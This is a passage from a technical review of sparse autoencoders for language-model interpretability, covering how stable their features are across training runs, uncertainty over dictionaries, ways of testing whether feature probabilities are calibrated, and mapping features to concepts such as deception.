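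They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. More common features were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, whereas for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, the figure was at most 15%.

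They explain splitting with a family of three features: "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one atom, an SAE learns a blend that is active for every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so the general feature disappears. With three, it can represent each feature separately. The SAEs followed this pattern for words that begin with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words that activated the general "a" feature.

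| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Allowing more active features in the smaller SAEs removed the dip, so setting $k$ too low may cause much of the splitting. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that most commonly used SAEs have too few active features.

The results are good evidence that SAEs find a partly stable set of features, but they don't establish how many features there are in total. The experiments counted two atoms as matching if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. A cosine that high is very unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions, but the matched atoms can still differ substantially. Even with this threshold, about 30% of the atoms at width 4,096 had no match in at least one larger SAE. Similar SAEs might also agree because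 they make the same mistakes, such as cutting a curve into the same arcs. Peng and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that small groups of features can trace the curves for dates and colours, which suggests that curved structure can arise from ordinary features that occur together. They have not yet tested the theory on the token-level activations that most SAEs decompose.

The proven guarantee is also much weaker than the experimental results. If frequencies fall as $1/i^a$ with $a$ above 1, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to $m^{1-1/a}$, where $m$ is the width. For $a = 2$ and a width of 4,096, that is 64 times an unknown constant, but nearly 3,000 atoms persisted in the experiments. Ayonrinde found an exponent close to 1 for SAE features on GPT-2, and at that exponent the guarantee would cover almost no features. An exponent of 1 would also correspond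 to $\gamma = 1$ in the three-parameter IBP, which is just outside the range that the prior allows.

The number of features above a chosen frequency, such as one token in 10,000, is more useful than the total, because wider dictionaries keep adding rare features. This count would exclude the false features that occur at a single token, and a Bayesian model can give a posterior for it. Researchers could then refit the model with a higher cap on the number of atoms, or refit it on different text, and check whether the estimate stays the same.

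## Accounting for uncertainty about the dictionary itself

Even if a refitted model finds the same number of features, the features themselves may differ. An inclusion probability computed with one dictionary $D$ is conditional on $D$ and ignores this. To remove the condition, we would have to average over all the dictionaries that could explain the data, weighted by their posterior probability:

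$$P(z_i = 1 \mid x, \text{data}) = \int P(z_i = 1 \mid x, D)\; p(D \mid \text{data})\; dD$$

Call the first probability inside the integral $r_i(D)$. The variance of $z_i$ then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(1-r_i)\big] + \mathrm{Var}(r_i)$$

The variance in whether a feature is active is the sum of the variance that would remain if we knew the dictionary and the variance that comes from not knowing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the posterior weight is on dictionaries under which the feature has a 98% probability of being active, and half is on dictionaries under which that probability is 10%. The average is 54%, and 78% of the variance comes from not knowing the dictionary. Someone with a single dictionary would report either 98% or 10% and would not see that other plausible dictionaries disagree.

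### How much dictionaries differ between seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. On a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 atoms shared only 30% of their features.

They compared the SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,768 atoms, 42% of features were shared. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

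Many of these unmatched features look meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was about 0.10. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

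Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on GPT-2 and calculated how often each atom $d_i$ of one SAE reappeared in the other 95:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The average was about 0.75. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, compared with 56% and only 1.3% on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These results look much better than 30%, but the matching rule is more lenient because it ignores the encoder. The dictionaries were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

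Shared starting weights can make dictionaries look more stable than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement among them may partly reflect the shared seed. Archetypal SAEs tie their atoms to examples in the training data, and Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, attribute the apparent stability of these SAEs to a shared initialisation too.

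### Instability that better training can remove

Some of the disagreement comes from massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values cause the first principal component (PC1) alone to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied.

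An SAE can rebuild this one direction in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be PC1, $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and $a$ the amount of $v$ in the input. Two atoms at an angle $\theta$ on either side of $v$ reproduce it exactly:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

At 60 degrees, each atom has an activation of $a$, and the atoms' sideways components cancel. A second training run could replace $u$ with another perpendicular direction and do equally well, but the cosine between its atoms and the first run's would have a magnitude of only 0.25.

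These atoms, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, also appear far more important than they are. Deleting one of the two leaves the other's sideways component uncancelled. At 60 degrees this causes a squared error of $a^2$, as much as deleting both. Tiles therefore rank near the top when researchers order features by how much deleting each one worsens the language model's predictions. On GPT-2, only 5.5% of the 50 top-ranked features had a match in another run, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary.

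Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activation vectors before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This raised sharing among the top 50 features on GPT-2 to 73%. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, the top-50 sharing rate at block 12 was 8% without the correction and 92% with it, while at block 3 the correction lifted the rate from 14% to 68%. At the final block, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, the rate was already 96% without the correction.

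Adding an L1 penalty to TopK had a similar effect. TopK does not penalize large activations, so it does not favor one atom along $v$ with activation $a$ over two tiles, each at 60 degrees to $v$, with a total activation of $2a$. With the penalty, top-50 sharing on GPT-2 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. In Bayesian terms, the L1 penalty is a Laplace prior, which favors the single atom even though both solutions fit the data equally well. A Gaussian slab might not, because it penalizes squared strengths, and splitting an activation between two atoms within 45 degrees of $v$ lowers the sum of squares. The prior on the switches would penalize the second active feature, but for a massive activation the reduction in the Gaussian penalty could be larger.

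These corrections mostly change which features rank highest. Tiles make up only about 1% of active features, and removing PC1 left sharing across the whole GPT-2 dictionary at 44%. Sharing stayed between 44% and 68% across all the models tested.

Other causes affect more of the dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung point out that standard training lets a feature's encoder and decoder directions drift apart. They forced the inner product of the two to equal 1, which made dictionaries more similar across seeds and nearly eliminated dead features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features on GPT-2 also fell with longer training, but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

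*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that BatchTopK SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B activations reconstructed them nearly as well as an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. But by Paulo and Belrose's standard, only 2% of their features matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, so the dictionary was still changing long after reconstruction was good.

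A stronger penalty can increase agreement between runs, but it can also increase the error. On Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan raised sharing across the whole dictionary from 62.5% to 79.4% with a penalty that increased the error outside PC1 by about 3%. A penalty ten times larger raised sharing to 92.8%, but the number of active features fell from 64 to 8 and the error more than doubled. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same trade-off in ordinary ReLU SAEs. In these, 81% of features were stable, but the SAEs explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. A strong enough prior would make every run agree whatever the data, so agreement obtained this way isn't necessarily evidence that the atoms are right.

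### Unstable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the remaining instability is structured. Individual unstable atoms rarely reappear, but together they occupy a similar region of the activation space in every run. Measured by effective rank, they spread over about 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable atoms. The main directions of this region in one SAE described the unstable atoms of another SAE well.

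A region this large needs careful interpretation, since a random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture 59% of a vector's squared length on average. In a second, more convincing test, a classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one SAE did almost as well on the atoms of another.

Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the effect with synthetic data whose true features were known. Of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs nearly always recovered the other 80, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so different runs can learn different directions. They acknowledge that this need not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

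If it does explain a feature, that feature's individual inclusion probability means little. A Bayesian model could instead report the probability that at least one feature in the group is active, which can still be meaningful, as in the earlier case of two nearly identical atoms.

Unstable features also seem to matter less on average. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower frequency, and still found much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. But a safety researcher may be looking for a rare feature that has little effect on average performance.

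Training dozens of SAEs to identify unstable features takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) predicted stability from six statistics of a single run on Pythia-70M, including how often a feature is active and how much it contributes to reconstruction. The prediction had an AUROC of 0.869, so it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It scored 0.816 alone, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency.

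Atoms in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected crowding to give training more freedom to choose different directions. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. This suggests that the stable features are the same features, not accidental matches made more likely by crowding. It doesn't contradict the shared-subspace explanation, which concerns the unstable features.

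The stability labels are rough. Lim and colleagues mostly compared each feature with only two other runs, so a feature that reappears in half of all runs has a 25% chance of being labelled stable and the same chance of being labelled unstable. A check with four other runs gave similar results. All the runs used the same data order, which probably increased agreement between them. The runs also included the first token of each text, where activation vectors were typically far longer than elsewhere, so massive activations may have affected the results.

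### What a posterior over dictionaries looks like

The order of the atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary. Swapping two atoms, along with their switches and strengths, doesn't change how well the model fits the data. A dictionary of 16,384 different atoms has about $10^{61{,}936}$ equally probable orderings. *label.switching* (Papastamoulis, 2015) describes how this arbitrary order makes a sampler's raw output hard to interpret, because feature 7 in one draw may be feature 4,012 in the next.

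A sampler that moved freely among equivalent orderings of the dictionary's atoms would make simple averages useless. With 50 active features per token, all 16,384 atoms would have the same average inclusion probability, about 0.3%. If strengths can also be negative, flipping the signs of both an atom and its strengths leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the average atom would be zero. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) nevertheless treats label switching as a requirement for showing that a sampler has converged, because a sampler that never switches has not explored the whole posterior.

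Features therefore have to be matched across draws before averaging. *Bayesian Finite Mixture Models* (2024) clusters the components from all draws and keeps only the draws in which every component falls into a different cluster. In an example with three clusters, this discards less than 1% of draws. This method would fail for a large dictionary, because even if each of 16,384 atoms had an independent 99.9% chance of falling into its own cluster, only about one draw in 13 million would survive.

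Factor analysis, which also describes data as sums of weighted directions, has other remedies. *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018) sorts the columns by the position of their first nonzero entry, fixes their signs, and averages the draws into inclusion probabilities. This suits atoms that are mostly zeros, but an SAE's atoms usually have no zero entries. *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching* (Poworoznek, Ferrari and Dunson, 2021) rotates each draw into a standard form. It then matches columns greedily, allowing for changes of order and sign, which is closer to what SAE researchers do.

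Whether two atoms pointing in opposite directions count as the same feature should depend on the model. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) matches atoms by the absolute value of the cosine, which treats them as the same. This is right for a Gaussian slab, where coefficients can take either sign, but SAE activations are never negative, so opposite directions in an SAE are different features.

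One can also avoid labels altogether. *A Bayesian Feature Allocation Model for Identification of Cell Subpopulations* (2020) summarises each draw by a table of pairs of rows, which does not depend on column order. But different sets of features can produce the same pairwise table, as in the earlier example with three tokens.

After matching, the posterior may still have several modes, or separate peaks, corresponding to different dictionaries. Their relative weights are extremely sensitive to fit. If one dictionary's log-probability per token is a millionth of a nat higher than another's, then over a billion tokens it becomes $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, times as probable. The exact posterior could therefore put nearly all its weight on one dictionary and its reorderings, even though training finds many that fit almost equally well.

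Such certainty would be misleading, because the calculation treats tokens as independent and assumes that the model is correct. No amount of data can break exact ties, however. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on a full dataset and on a fixed fraction of it converge on the same features as the data grow, but only if training finds the best solution and every best solution has the same atoms. TopK violates the second condition because it can represent PC1 in many ways.

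### Ensembles, bootstraps and local draws

No one can compute the posterior over dictionaries for a language model, so researchers need an approximation. The easiest one to build is an ensemble of SAEs trained from different seeds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that different starting points usually lead to different local minima, and that a new seed normally also changes the order of the data. An ensemble shows solutions that training can reach, but it weights them equally regardless of how probable they are.

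*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) averages the reconstructions of several SAEs. This reduces the variance of the reconstruction but doesn't match features between the SAEs, so it gives no probabilities for them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from those. The new SAE reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one. It scored slightly higher on single-feature probing (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly lower on two tests that delete features.

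An ensemble of Bayesian feature models could provide averaged inclusion probabilities, but the share of dictionaries in which each feature reappears should be a separate number. Suppose a feature has a match in 40 of 95 other dictionaries and an average inclusion probability of 95% in those 40. Counting the other 55 as zeros would lower the average to 40%, which confuses doubt about whether the feature exists with doubt about whether it is active. Those 55 dictionaries may also represent the same content with different atoms.

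A bootstrap measures how much the result depends on the training text by refitting the model on documents drawn at random, with replacement, from the original collection. Drawing individual tokens instead would wrongly treat them as independent. Each resample contains about 63% of the original documents, so a feature that occurs in only one document is missing from about 37% of resamples. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* rejects bootstrapping as impractical because of the memory and storage it needs. Giving each document a random weight as it streams past would avoid storing separate datasets, but every refit would still need a full training run.

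Sampling the posterior around one solution takes the least computation. It starts from a fitted dictionary and samples small changes to it, for example with a Gibbs sampler that never leaves the nearest mode. Suppose that the noise at each token and the feature's contribution both have a typical length of 1, and that we know when the feature is active. After $n$ appearances, the error in the atom has a length of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is an angle of 0.6 degrees after 10,000 appearances and 18 degrees after 10. A matching threshold of 0.7 cosine similarity allows about 45 degrees, so nearly every atom would match itself from draw to draw, including those that no other seed would find.

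| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble over seeds | Different solutions that training reaches | Their posterior weights, and the effect of different training text |
| Bootstrap over documents from one seed | Dependence on the training text | Solutions that training reaches only from other starting points |
| Posterior draws around one solution | Small errors in the atoms | All other solutions |

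Using a new seed for each bootstrap resample would cover the first two sources of variation together. Ten such runs of BeFOND at its largest width, with 50 million tokens each, would take nearly six days at the speed reported earlier. None of the methods would reveal an error common to every run.

### Whether there is a true dictionary

Treating the dictionary as uncertain assumes that a correct one exists. Paulo and Belrose doubt this, and regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

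Disagreement between seeds does not prove that no true dictionary exists. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a loss with many local optima, which can cause it even when there is a true dictionary. In the synthetic data of Gerasimov and colleagues, all 100 features were real, including the 20 that the SAEs failed to recover consistently.

Curved representations provide a better argument. In the earlier example of a circle for the time of day, shifting all 32 features by 20 minutes would give an equally good dictionary, and nothing in the network would make either dictionary the correct one. A posterior would spread over all such shifts, and the probability that a particular feature is active would depend on an arbitrary choice.

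Two works from the company Goodfire question whether a learned dictionary is needed at all. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied neurons in the feed-forward layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, and short descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when tested against random text. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

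If a trained network's neurons are themselves interpretable, much of the uncertainty about the dictionary disappears, because the neurons do not depend on the seed of a second model. Some uncertainty would move to the neurons' descriptions, since when a neuron with two roles activates, it may be serving either one. Comparing a neuron's description against random text is also an easy test, because most random passages are unrelated to the neuron's topic. Many SAEs decompose the activation vector passed between layers, to which many neurons contribute at once, and finding interpretable neurons does not by itself determine how to divide that vector into parts.

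Reproducible features are the best evidence against the claim that SAE dictionaries are arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The SAEs' features could still score highly on interpretability, but a much smaller share of them were stable. Stability therefore depends on what the network learned, not just on the SAE's design. Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features also gives conditions under which a unique dictionary exists.

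Reproducibility does not prove that a dictionary is correct. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data, but they need not be the network's features. The random-network test shows that trained networks have structure that SAEs find repeatedly, but the SAEs could still all misdescribe that structure in the same way. Agreement between methods with different priors would be stronger evidence than agreement between seeds. Within the same network, some directions may be well determined and others determined only as a group.

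## Testing whether the stated probabilities are calibrated

A feature model is calibrated if its inclusion probabilities match how often features are actually active. For example, a feature should be active in about 30% of the cases where the model gives it a 30% chance. Neither good reconstruction nor a reproducible dictionary guarantees calibration. Testing calibration requires knowing which features are really active. Nobody knows this for a language model, so the first tests have to use synthetic data.

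### Synthetic data with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard test of this kind, with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. For each input, a program selects which features are on, draws a strength for each and adds up their directions, scaled by those strengths. About 34 features are on per input, and some are far more common than others. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can be on only if its parent is on, as "golden retriever" would require "dog". Features with the same parent are never on together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

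This is a best case for SAEs, because every feature is a fixed direction. Even so, with the recommended 4,096 atoms, the best SAE type (Matryoshka) reached an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines precision, the share of a feature's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of its true occurrences that the SAE detects. Classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974, so the activation vectors contain most of the information that the SAEs miss.

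*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports a harder version with 16,384 atoms, one for each true feature. In the table, recovery is the average cosine between the true directions and their matched atoms. The modified baselines have different sparsity targets and extra steps to revive inactive atoms.

| Method | Recovery | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter |
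|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.726 |
| Matching Pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 |
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.729 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.585 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.846 |

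BeFOND is clearly ahead, but the modifications close much of the gap, so a comparison with the unmodified SAEs exaggerates its advantage.

None of these scores measures calibration. Recovery depends only on the atoms. F1 counts a BeFOND feature as on whenever its probability exceeds 0.5, so it treats 0.51 and 0.999 the same. Multiplying every log-odds by 10 would turn a probability of 0.6 into 0.98 and leave F1 unchanged.

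BeFOND's settings for this test also make good calibration unlikely. With 200 steps and $\beta = 1.6$, its rolling prior counts the evidence about 125 times, compared with 6.7 times for the widest dictionary on Gemma-2-2B. The settings also cap the average starting probability at 0.03%, which implies at most five active features per input, when there are about 34. The F1 scores suggest that these settings work well for detecting features, but the probabilities can still be inaccurate.

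### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability and plots the average prediction in each bin against the fraction that came true. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses 15 equal bins and puts a histogram under each diagram to show how many predictions are in each bin, since a point based on only a dozen predictions is unreliable.

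Two numbers are common summaries. With $N$ predictions $p_i$ and true states $z_i$, and with $n_b$ predictions in bin $b$, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score are

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar p_b - f_b\big|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - z_i)^2$$

where $\bar p_b$ is the average prediction in the bin and $f_b$ is the fraction of its features that were active. Lower is better for both. The following invented example has 100,000 predictions, each about one feature at one token.

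| Stated probability | Predictions | Average prediction | Fraction active | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 98,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 800 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8–1 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The ECE is 0.0044. The Brier score is 0.0069 if every prediction equals its bin's average. A model that predicted 1.084%, the overall fraction active, for every input would have a perfect ECE of zero but a worse Brier score of 0.0107. The Brier score penalises both miscalibration and uninformative predictions, so it should accompany the ECE.

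There appears to be no published reliability diagram for inclusion probabilities, either of language-model features or on SynthSAEBench. SAE papers use the word "calibration" for other things. In *MetaSAEs* (2026), it means setting each feature's threshold so that the feature is active as often as it was under BatchTopK. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) measures how deleting SAE features changes the calibration of the language model's answers.

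The closest example comes from another field. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) gives each possible link in a network, such as one between two genes, a posterior probability of existing. On simulated networks, links with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4 averaged 28%, but only 6.7% were real, although this bin held only a few dozen links. Links above 0.8 averaged 99%, and 93.6% were real. The paper calls this good calibration at the extremes, but 6.4% of these links were false, about six times the 1% implied by their probabilities. That could be a serious discrepancy for a safety monitor that acts on near-certain features.

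### Why rare features need their own test

In the invented table, the ECE is low only because 98% of the predictions are in the lowest bin, where almost every feature is off and the model correctly predicts probabilities near zero. In every other bin, the model is overconfident by 15 to 20 percentage points. The ECE for the 2,000 predictions above 0.2 is 0.17, about 40 times the overall ECE. On SynthSAEBench, where about 0.2% of features are on at a time, a model that always predicted zero would have an ECE and a Brier score of only 0.002.

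Pooling features can also hide errors that cancel out. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the same evidence implied a probability of 31% for a rare feature and 83% for a common one. If the two cases were equally frequent, a model that assigned 57% to both would look perfectly calibrated, although its probability would be 26 points too high for the rare feature and 26 points too low for the common one.

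The remedy is to draw a separate diagram for each range of feature frequencies and to report the bins above, say, 0.2 on their own. Measuring how often predictions of 90% come true, to within 5 percentage points (two standard errors), takes about 144 such predictions. If they are calibrated, the feature is active in about 130 of them, so the test needs at least 13 million tokens for a single feature that is active once in 100,000. Pooling features of similar frequency reduces the number of tokens needed.

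SynthSAEBench can generate hundreds of thousands of inputs per second, which is enough data to test calibration. But with its standard settings, its rarest features are active in about one input in 2,000, and features in a language model may be much rarer. Gao and colleagues found that the frequencies of SAE features are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, and during training they treated a feature as dead only if it had not been active for 10 million tokens. A model could pass on the standard settings and still be badly calibrated for a language model's rare features. The benchmark's users can change the frequencies, so they could test much rarer features.

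### Testing the inference and the model separately

If a model fails on synthetic data, the cause could be its assumptions, its inference method or its dictionary. Giving it the true dictionary removes the last of these. Simulation-based calibration then isolates the inference method. It draws switches, strengths and noise from the model's own prior, builds activation vectors from them, runs the inference method and compares the resulting probabilities with the switches it drew. If $r(x)$ is the exact inclusion probability for input $x$, then

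$$P(z = 1 \mid r(x) = r) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(z = 1 \mid x) \mid r(x) = r\big] = r$$

so exact Bayesian inference must be calibrated on these data, and any significant departure from the diagonal is a fault in the computation. The same method can test feature strengths. The true strength should be equally likely to fall at any rank among the posterior draws. If it is too often above or below all of them, the posterior is too narrow.

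Simulation-based calibration can reveal programming errors, a stuck sampler or a poor approximation, but not a wrong model, because the model itself generated the data. *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (2018) found that inclusion probabilities depend largely on the choice of slab. In the earlier case of a single atom with noise of variance 1, a feature that is on in 1% of tokens and has a component of 4 gets an inclusion probability of 81% if the slab has variance 9, but only 28% if it has variance 1. Each version would pass on data simulated from its own slab, but at most one can be right about a real network.

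Posterior predictive checks can reveal such modelling errors by fitting the model to real activation vectors, simulating new ones from it, and comparing the two sets on chosen statistics. For example, Gaussian noise with equal variance in 2,304 dimensions has a squared length that varies by only about 3% from token to token. If the squared length of the part of the real vectors that the model leaves unexplained varies much more, the noise model is wrong. One could also compare how often neighbouring tokens share features, or test whether later tokens need more features than earlier ones, as the results of Lubana and colleagues suggest.

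A failed check identifies a wrong assumption but doesn't measure the error in any particular inclusion probability. Passing the check doesn't establish that the features are real either, because a dictionary that cuts a circle into 32 arcs could also reproduce the data well.

On real text, the paraphrase test that Huang and colleagues used on SAEs could be a further check that needs no labels. They recommend reporting stability under paraphrase alongside reconstruction error. But stability can't replace a calibration test, because a model that gave every sentence the same probability would be perfectly stable.

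### How approximations distort the probabilities

Two common shortcuts break calibration even when the model is correct. One is to give the KL penalty a weight $\beta$ other than 1, which miscounts the evidence much as BeFOND's rolling prior does. With no other approximation, the log-odds of a single isolated feature become the prior log-odds plus $1/\beta$ times the logarithm of the evidence ratio. If a feature has a prior of 1% and the evidence favours it 99 to 1, its correct probability is 50%, but the model reports 9% with $\beta = 2$ and 99% with $\beta = 0.5$. Researchers often tune $\beta$ for sparsity or reconstruction, and neither criterion favours $\beta = 1$.

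The other shortcut is a mean-field family. In the two-atom example, it gave one feature an 85% probability of being active and the other 0.7%, when the correct probability was 46% for both. Over many such inputs, features given 85% and features given 0.7% would both be active about 46% of the time.

Recalibration can repair some of this. It takes cases with known answers and fits a function that converts the stated probabilities into observed frequencies. A simple version adjusts the log-odds $\ell$ to $a\ell + b$. For an isolated feature with prior log-odds $\ell_0$, the exact correction for a weighted KL penalty has this form:

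$$\ell_{\text{correct}} = \beta\,\ell - (\beta - 1)\,\ell_0$$

The second term depends on the feature's frequency, so a single correction for all features would be wrong for most of them. This is another reason to treat rare and common features separately.

Recalibration cannot restore information that the approximation has lost. If a mean-field model assigns 85% to both clear and ambiguous cases, recalibration can only replace 85% with the fraction of all these cases in which the feature is active. In the invented table, replacing each prediction with its bin's observed fraction would reduce the ECE to zero on those data, but would lower the Brier score only from 0.0069 to 0.0063. Most of the remaining score arises because the model does not fully separate active features from inactive ones.

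The correction also needs testing on fresh data. The true features are known only in simulations, so the correction will work on a language model only if the simulation resembles that model closely enough.

### From an active feature to a concept

"Feature 512 is active" and "the text involves deception" are different claims. Suppose that feature 512 has an inclusion probability of 95%. Suppose also that 40% of the texts in which it is active involve deception, compared with 1% of the others. If the rest of the activation vector carries no further information about deception, the probability that this text involves it is

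$$0.95 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.38$$

The inclusion probability could be perfectly calibrated and still be far too high as a probability of deception. The other two numbers have to come from human-labelled texts. A more direct approach is to fit a deception classifier on the inclusion probabilities of many features and then check its calibration on new labelled texts.

Many concepts probably correspond to several features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the example of "is letter L", which a network might represent with two features, "is capital L" and "is lowercase L". As in the two-atom example, the probability that at least one of them is on depends on how the two are related, so calibrating each feature separately does not ensure that the concept's probability is calibrated.

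Other concepts may not have a clear feature. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) looked for features in GPT-2 that track whether a statement is correct. Of 24,576 SAE features, 307 correlated significantly with correctness, but none explained as much as 6% of the variance. A linear classifier on the raw activations explained at least 35%. The SAE came from layer 6, while the classifier worked best at layer 11, so the difference between layers may account for part of the gap.

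Labelled data also have to match the setting in which people use the model. If half of the calibration texts are deceptive, a calibrated score of 80% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. If only one text in 1,000 is deceptive in the setting where people use the model, the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of 0.4%.

A calibrated probability for a concept also doesn't predict what will happen if someone changes the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that data on how features vary with a model's behaviour do not in general determine the effect of an intervention. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Deleting the feature that a standard method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349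 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions based on the model's gradients got the direction of such effects right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from linear classifiers.

### Guarantees without a Bayesian model

Some statistical methods give guarantees without a posterior. Model-X knockoffs control the share of false discoveries when someone searches thousands of features for those related to a label. The method makes a fake copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the label beyond what the real features provide. A classifier then receives both the real features and the copies, and each feature scores the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its copy's:

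$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

For a feature that adds nothing to the others, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features scoring below $-t$ therefore estimates the number of false discoveries above $t$. The method keeps the features above the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where $q$ is the target for the average share of false discoveries.

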